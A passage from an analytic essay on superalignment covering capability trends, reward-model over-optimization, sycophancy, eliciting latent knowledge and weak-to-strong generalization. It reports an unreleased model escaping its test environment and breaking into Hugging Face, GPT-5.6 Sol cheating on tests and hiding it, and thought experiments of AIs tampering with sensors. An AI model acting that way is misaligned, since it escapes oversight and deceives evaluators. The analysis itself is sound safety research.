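However, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows faster progress in early 2026. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a 5 December note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they turn extra output, such as longer reasoning, into better answers, and improving this skill raises benchmark scores even when the base model has hardly changed. OpenAI's earlier models may have gained mostly from this skill and its 2026 models more from better prediction. That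 could keep the capability trend fairly straight even as loss starts to fall much faster. METR labels the note a hypothesis and says it had less review than its reports. It seems likely that OpenAI's base models did improve unusually fast in 2026, but the sevenfold figure is not very reliable.

### Catching up after two weak years

If the improvement was real, it may still have been a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and computing power at once. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large training run of three to four months. gw treats this as the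 default explanation but does not insist that it is what happened.

The numbers fit it fairly well. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra's in November 2026, loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.04 a year on average, a quarter of the rate METR found for 2026. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, so the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve probably reflects both which model sizes the company chose to release and what it was able to train.

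Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year until April 2026, compared with 2–3% for OpenAI before the bend. Since then, both have fallen by slightly under 20% a year. The comparison is rough because different bodies of code have different limits on how predictable they can be. But it suggests that much of the difference between OpenAI's two rates comes from how slow the first one was.

Catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic also sped up. One possible reason is that AI systems have begun to do much of the research. METR examined this inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, but with only moderate confidence. EconoTimes' *METR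 Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one speedup, after which their capability scores rose about twice as fast. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The simplest explanation may be that both benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and that Anthropic got there later. If so, Anthropic's faster capability growth is evidence of good post-training but little evidence about its base models.

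If the gains come from a backlog of old research, OpenAI's loss would start to fall more slowly once that research was used up. If they come from AI-driven research, the rate could stay high or rise, and Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Models may also keep improving without more computing power for each one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the gains.

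### Predicting abilities from loss

Developers could not predict what their next model will be able to do from a loss curve, even a perfectly measured one. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most abilities affect very few of them. Suppose that finding security flaws in software matters for one token in 10,000, and that learning this skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.00045, which is about OpenAI's daily improvement at its 2026 rate. Developers would not be able to see from the curve that the model had learned the skill.

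The writer Gwern uses this kind of averaging to explain why loss curves are so smooth. As quoted in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion of a paper with that title, he believes that the total loss curve combines hundreds or thousands of separate learning curves, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. He imagines asking a forecaster at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, and the forecaster can only offer to extrapolate the loss curve.

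Some abilities also appear suddenly because partial success gets no credit. In the fifty-step argument described earlier, making each step somewhat more reliable turned almost certain failure into frequent success. Loss could fall steadily while the model failed an exam many times and then abruptly passed.

The paper under discussion treats this as a reason for optimism. It found that more than 92% of reported cases of sudden ("emergent") abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires an exact match. Much of the suddenness disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit or used test sets large enough to catch a small model's rare successes. A developer with the right measure might therefore be able to predict an ability before it appears. Critics in the discussion reply that the researchers chose these measures after seeing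 the jumps, and ask which abilities anyone has used them to predict in advance.

Others have since tried to make such predictions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard formulas for loss could not accurately model performance on tasks. Instead, they used results from a series of small models to predict a larger model's loss on a particular task, then predicted its score from that loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) extends forecasting to mathematics and coding, where a model must write out a solution. One of its methods uses the probability that models trained with less compute assign to reference solutions. These techniques are useful for forecasting abilities that someone has already thought to test, but reference solutions may not exist for work that no human can do.

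The premise that *each* improvement brings abilities *nobody* predicted is therefore too strong. Developers can partly forecast performance on named tasks, and a small improvement may bring nothing important that is new. The premise is nearly true for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's curve. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68–0.70, at least in overfeed.news' summary, gives a level of loss but no specific ability. Reinforcement learning can also produce unexpected results, as the three Claude Sonnet models in the table gained more than ten points with no change in loss.

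### When post-training was faster

The history of 2023 to 2025 is a serious problem for the argument. Because loss differed so little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The step from GPT-4o to o3, discussed above, was the most striking case. Conversely, GPT-4.5's base model had a loss 0.026 lower than o3's, more than a year's progress at the old rate, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3.

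Capability progress accelerated during this period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning models and other models, and found that the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Base models were not improving faster than post-training in 2025, at least at OpenAI.

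Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first is that the gains may also have been a one-off. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests that reinforcement learning sped up progress because developers rapidly raised its share of computing power towards that of pretraining. On this account, the speed-up ends once the two shares are about equal, and its lasting effect might be to bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. This is plausible, but progress did not obviously slow afterwards. In the table, OpenAI gained another 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

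The other reply is that post-training drew on abilities the models already had from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the early work on reasoning models in mid-2023 as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". If base models of GPT-4's generation already held much of what o3 could do, developers needed about two years to get it out, and a large amount of ability stayed latent in the meantime, much as the argument claims. But the amount still latent in OpenAI's models probably shrank from 2023 to 2025.

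The gap between what base models can do and what post-training draws out may have started to widen in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell much faster while the general capability indices kept to their earlier trend, as one would expect if the new base models had gained abilities that post-training had yet to draw out. But METR's explanation fits the same data without a widening gap, and a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in index points. A decisive test would be to keep one of the 2026 base models and see how much more capability developers could get from it two years later.

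### Training for conduct

This section has so far compared two ways of making models more capable. The argument for superalignment is mostly about whether models behave as people intend, and success at post-training for capability is little evidence that post-training can also produce the intended behavior. A program can check answers in mathematics and programming but cannot easily check whether a model is honest. Epoch AI points out that the measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on math and programming, and that progress may have been slower elsewhere.

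*RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese report by 新智元, summarizes Pachocki's essay on why he thinks both current ways of getting models to behave well fall short. Developers can reward good behaviour in reinforcement learning, but what the model learns applies only to the kinds of situation that training covered. They can also rely on the general sense of good conduct that a model picks up from human writing in pretraining. This applies more widely, but it fails under heavy optimization, when a model that is trying hard to solve a problem learns to rationalize its preferred course of action.

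A security incident in 2026 illustrates the first weakness. According to the same report, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer to a test problem. Throughout, it followed a rule against manipulating people into giving it access. Training had taught it that rule but not the broader point that it shouldn't break into a company at all. This is good evidence that methods built on known failures can miss new ones, but a single incident can't show that the methods are improving more slowly than the models.

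There is also evidence that conduct has been getting better. The report says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was clearly better aligned than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower is better, and the scores improved with the strength of the base model:

- Haiku 5.5, the weakest, scored 3.19.
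- Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10.
- Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.
- Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

Kaplan's explanation is that more intelligent base models generalize better from alignment training. He worries more about reinforcement learning, because Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and a badly designed reward in any one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what people wanted. One reason he objects to limits based on loss alone is that holding base models back and compensating with more reinforcement learning could make models behave worse.

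This is the most direct evidence against the idea that better base models are harder to control, but it is weak. It covers only four models, all from one developer. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognizing that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behavior. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. A lower rate of misconduct in a more capable model also need not mean less danger, since each failure could do more damage.

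### The version that survives

Base models did not improve faster than post-training at OpenAI for most of 2023 to 2025, but they may have begun to in 2026. A more durable version of the claim is that models' abilities, whatever their source, grow faster than developers' knowledge of how the models will behave. Pretraining and RLVR both improve models against an automatic score. No such score exists for behavior in unfamiliar situations, so developers have to discover each kind of failure, decide what the model should have done, and test whether the correction holds.

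Suppose that work takes six months for each new set of abilities. At OpenAI's old rate, loss would fall by 0.011 in that time, and the next model would differ little from the one developers had just studied. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall by 0.078, more than half the entire improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if safety methods improved every year, developers would still be releasing models whose failures they had not had time to find. Sudden progress in reinforcement learning would cause the same problem without any fall in loss.

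This version would be wrong if AI systems took over enough of the work to keep the delay short, or if good conduct reliably carried over to new situations as base models improved. The Claude scores are slight evidence for the second possibility, but they come from a single generation, so they can't show a trend. So far, researchers have argued about whether control is falling further behind more than they have measured it.

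The case for caution doesn't depend entirely on whether base models are improving faster than post-training. In a September 2026 passage quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His judgement is about how much control developers have now, so if he is right, the shortfall would be dangerous even if it had stopped growing.

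## Why supervision weakens as models grow stronger

Safety post-training relies on people to judge which behaviour is good. As models take on harder work, people make more mistakes in judging it, and training can build those mistakes into the model's behaviour. The harm depends on the kind of mistake and on how hard developers optimize for people's approval.

### From a mistaken preference to a habit

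Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model can either agree with him or correct him. In RLHF, a bias among raters reaches the model's behaviour in four steps:

1. Raters compare the two answers. Agreement feels friendlier, so they choose it 60% of the time.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is an answer's reward. A 60% preference therefore gives agreement a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.
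3. With the earlier penalty of β = 0.2, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6.
4. The trained model agrees more often. If the base model agreed 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 76% of the time.

A mild preference among raters has become the model's normal behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs. It proves that the raters' bias carries over even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly.

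They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, generating 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, having more candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimization therefore amplifies the reward model's good judgements as readily as its bad ones. It also has little effect where the base model almost never gives the mistaken answer.

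### Random and systematic errors

Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each rater picks the *worse* answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from about 75% of the time with 11 raters to about 98% with 101.

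Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized a quarter of the labels, and the reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark. The score was 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them random. Some consistent errors are harmless too. Accuracy hardly changed when the paper shifted the ratings systematically, presumably because a rater who is equally harsh on every answer still ranks them in the same order.

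The harmful errors correlate with a feature that the model can change, such as length or confidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested for them by altering one feature at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. It found that reward models magnified slight patterns in the human data. Further training on pairs in which the altered answer was marked as worse reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under similar conditions may err in the same direction, and that a reward model will probably learn the error. Its example is a small shift in preference, from 50% to 53%. In the calculation above, that shift would raise the frequency of a behaviour from 50% to about 65%.

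Raters' errors probably become more systematic as the work gets harder. Raters may make different occasional mistakes on an answer they understand, but when they don't understand it, they have to rely on signs such as fluency, and they are likely to rely on the same ones.

### Approving a million lines of code

Suppose a reviewer must approve a million lines of code that he cannot follow. Just reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so he reads 10,000 lines chosen at random. If the code contains 1,000 ordinary bugs, about ten will be in his sample, and he may recognize the familiar ones. But the sample has only a 1% chance of including a backdoor hidden on a single line, and he probably wouldn't understand that line if he read it.

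A person reviewing a model's code can spot familiar bugs, run the tests and check whether the comments make sense. A model trained on the reviewer's approvals will learn to avoid those bugs, pass the tests and write reassuring comments. The training doesn't discourage faults that the reviewer can't see, and it may even favour hiding a fault when that is easier than fixing it.

Companies already face a mild version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Human review became the bottleneck, and the company kept pace by using AI review and automatic approval for some changes. Changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, while changes that reversed earlier work rose only 1.4-fold. This is mildly reassuring, although faults that nobody noticed would not have led to reversals.

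*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written changes received no review. AI can help with the reading, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using it for review removes the difficulties caused by volume. These findings all concern code that reviewers could have understood with enough time. Work that they could not understand even with more time should be harder to review.

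### How far one can trust a reward model

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model usually helps at first and later does harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much optimization it takes before the harm begins. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against each smaller one, and scored the results with the large one.

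In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty above, sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is zero again, so the selected answers are no better than ordinary ones.

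| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 | 2.50 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The experiments went up to n = 60,000, so the last two rows only illustrate the formula. With some reward models, however, the true reward started to fall before n reached that limit. The small reward model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d).

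Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. Random noise alone does not explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, and more optimization would still help.

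One result counts against the idea that stronger models automatically exploit a reward model more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, the researchers compared only two sizes and thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The experiment also treats the large reward model's scores as the true reward, so it measures how badly a copy of that model can fail but not the large model's own mistakes.

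Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection over-optimizes at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

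Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9%, and doubling the gain would take around 10²² comparisons. The law fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

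The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. If they keep collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that they can optimize further before the true reward falls. The new comparisons would not correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Over-optimization is often a gradual form of it, as when answers grow longer without getting better. Reward hacking can also be a distinct trick, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

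Such tricks are now common enough to make measurements unreliable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes cheat after explicit instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

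Judges caught these cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it knows of no undetected cheating in its published results, but AISI would not know about cheating its reviewers missed. AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, warns that fixing the hacks developers catch is likely to leave the ones that are harder to catch. Suppose a model could learn 80 crude hacks and 20 subtle ones, and developers remove 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. That leaves 4 crude hacks and 16 subtle ones, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 80%.

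The best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool people is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge programs and answers to questions about stories. After RLHF, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

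In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious faults in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for the model to find the answer, and the reward model was given none of the story. When they gave both models the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Neither version tested the case most relevant to superalignment, in which the model has the whole story and the judge does not.

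### Knowing and telling

A judge who cannot inspect a model's work might ask the model about it, but the answers might not be honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same.

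To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. Its developers therefore train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases in which people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could pass:

- The direct translator puts what the AI knows about the diamond into human terms.
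- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

If people are right in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when the evidence would fool a person, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

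Human mistakes can favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong. The translator disagrees with those 50 labels, but the simulator can match every label if the mistakes are systematic, because it can predict them. It has no such advantage when the mistakes are random slips.

The argument proves that perfect answers wherever people can check do not establish honesty elsewhere, because a dishonest reporter could give the same answers. It leaves open whether training would produce such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" which reporter training would find, and they think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer. They reject any training strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure, however unlikely. That is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it does not estimate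 how often real training would fail.

The argument also doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble. One proposal is to have a person tamper with the vault and then label the case, since that person knows things an observer would miss. A simulator that reasoned as well as the best-informed human would still pass. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers. Experiments that train strong models on weaker models' labels offer some evidence about whether real models tend to report what they know or imitate their supervisors.

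### Is judging easier than doing?

Optimists reply that judging work is easier than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take months, but anyone with a computer can multiply them in an instant to check the answer. The formal proofs discussed earlier are also easier to check than to find. The optimists are right wherever a quick and complete check exists, however strong the model becomes. Tests for code come close to such a check if they cover what matters and the model can't interfere with them.

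When right answers are rare, even a judge with low error rates can accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Only about one in six accepted answers is right. Training also searches for answers that the judge accepts. If each wrong answer has an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the judge, a search through 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. So a judge that is reliable on typical answers may still be fooled during training.

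Research on AI judges has produced mixed results. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that the advantage of judging is fragile when the judge is imperfect, and cases where models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to filter the answers of models of different strengths. The filter helped weak-to-medium models most, perhaps partly because stronger models left fewer mistakes to catch. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a combination of weak judges outperformed other methods by 18.3% on average and kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew. Combining judges should help most when they make different mistakes.

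A research direction is much harder to judge than a proof. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked experts which of two ideas from their own field had worked better in experiments. On 45 pairs, the majority of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of past papers was right 64.4% of the time. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 34% to 64%, and they spent only nine minutes on each judgement. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that experts can quickly recognize a promising idea.

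The trained model's success also suggests a remedy, which is to train judges on outcomes instead of opinions when an experiment can settle which idea was better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas for this purpose. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can test than about automating conceptual work. Aschenbrenner has relied on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, but *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog* objects that people who can spot a bad paper may still be unable to tell a good one from a great one.

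Long-term effects are even harder to judge, because the judge has to decide before they appear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. Some experts had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI's tests had not detected a problem. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

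Users could judge whether they liked an answer, but not how months of such answers would affect them. OpenAI could correct the flattery within days because it is easy to recognize once people look for it. If a harm took years to appear, developers would have no reliable labels to train against until it had happened.

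## Weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels performs better than that supervisor. Developers cannot always remove the supervisor's mistakes, but the model may not learn them. If it already understands the task from pretraining, the labels may only need to indicate which task the supervisor means. If developers could depend on this generalization, they could train systems to do work that no person can fully judge.

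Researchers study the effect by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They choose tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the large model during training, and use them afterwards to measure its performance.

### Performance gap recovered

Such an experiment produces three scores. The weak score belongs to the small model. The weak-to-strong score belongs to the large model after training on the small model's labels. The strong ceiling is what the same large model scores after training on correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

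PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the large model 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The PGR is unreliable when the weak score is close to the ceiling. With a weak score of 88 and a ceiling of 90, a large model that scores 89 also has a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point error in measuring its score would change the PGR to 0 or 1.

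### OpenAI's experiment

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so the largest had used about ten million times as much as the smallest. For the language and reward-modelling tasks, they trained a small model on correct answers to half of the data, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. The chess experiments followed the same plan with separate sets of 50,000 puzzles. There were three types of task:

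- The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions.
- In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move.
- In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two answers people had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's own training.

In almost every combination of models, the student beat its supervisor, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

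| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some closely matched pairs | PGR fell | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement | Further text prediction on the answers to be compared |

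The poor result on reward modelling matters most for superalignment because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. They raised the PGR to about 0.3–0.4 by training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, before the main training, and by stopping the main training at the best point. But they chose that point using correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

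### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement came from the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. For each example, the student minimizes

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the target answer, as pretraining loss does for the next token. α sets the weight on the student's own predictions. Minimizing this sum is the same as training on a blend of the two targets.

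Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that a statement is true and the student gives 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's probability up to 100% and gives it a weight α, here 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training therefore raises the student's probability slightly. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of the run, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence at the start.

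With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it suits only questions with a few possible answers. It also used some information about the correct answers. The researchers had balanced the datasets so that about half the correct answers were "yes", and they set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers were "yes" too. Using this information made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

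*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* takes the idea further by training the strong model to predict whether it can already answer a question, and leaving out weak labels that might make the model worse. This outperformed methods that always use the weak labels. Both approaches assume that the strong model is usually right when it is confident. If it had picked up a confident misconception in pretraining, they would prevent the supervisor's correct labels from fixing it.

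### Why a student can beat its teacher

The simplest reason a student can outperform its teacher is that random mistakes cancel out. When Burns and colleagues trained a student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the weak model's error rate, the student became much more accurate than the labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) also finds this effect in a simplified mathematical model, where a student can always improve on its teacher if most of the teacher's error comes from variance, meaning error that depends on which data the teacher happened to learn from.

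Small models also make systematic mistakes, and a student can outperform them only if those mistakes are hard for it to reproduce. To test this, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce their rules exactly, and it hardly improved on them. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to memorize them. A large pretrained model seems to learn the real task more easily than it learns a smaller model's errors, at least from limited data.

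The student and teacher may also know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, since the teacher has learned about the task from correct labels and the student has knowledge from pretraining that the teacher lacks. To the extent that this is right, the gain comes partly from teaching and not purely from elicitation, so it would be smaller where people have little to teach.

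A student can lose its advantage through too much training. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its teacher exactly and have a PGR of zero. In OpenAI's experiments with a large capability gap between teacher and student, accuracy often peaked before the student had seen all the data once, then began to fall. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in small image-processing networks. With plentiful data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining can then make it worse. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also warns that excessive optimization makes a student rely too much on weak labels. Overfitting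 a teacher's labels in this way resembles reward over-optimization.

### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain under certain conditions. They considered tasks in which the model predicts a number, and measured error as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Their result is

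error(student, truth) ≤ error(teacher, truth) − error(student, teacher)

The last term is the misfit, which measures how far the student remains from its teacher's labels after training on them. The student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least this amount. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

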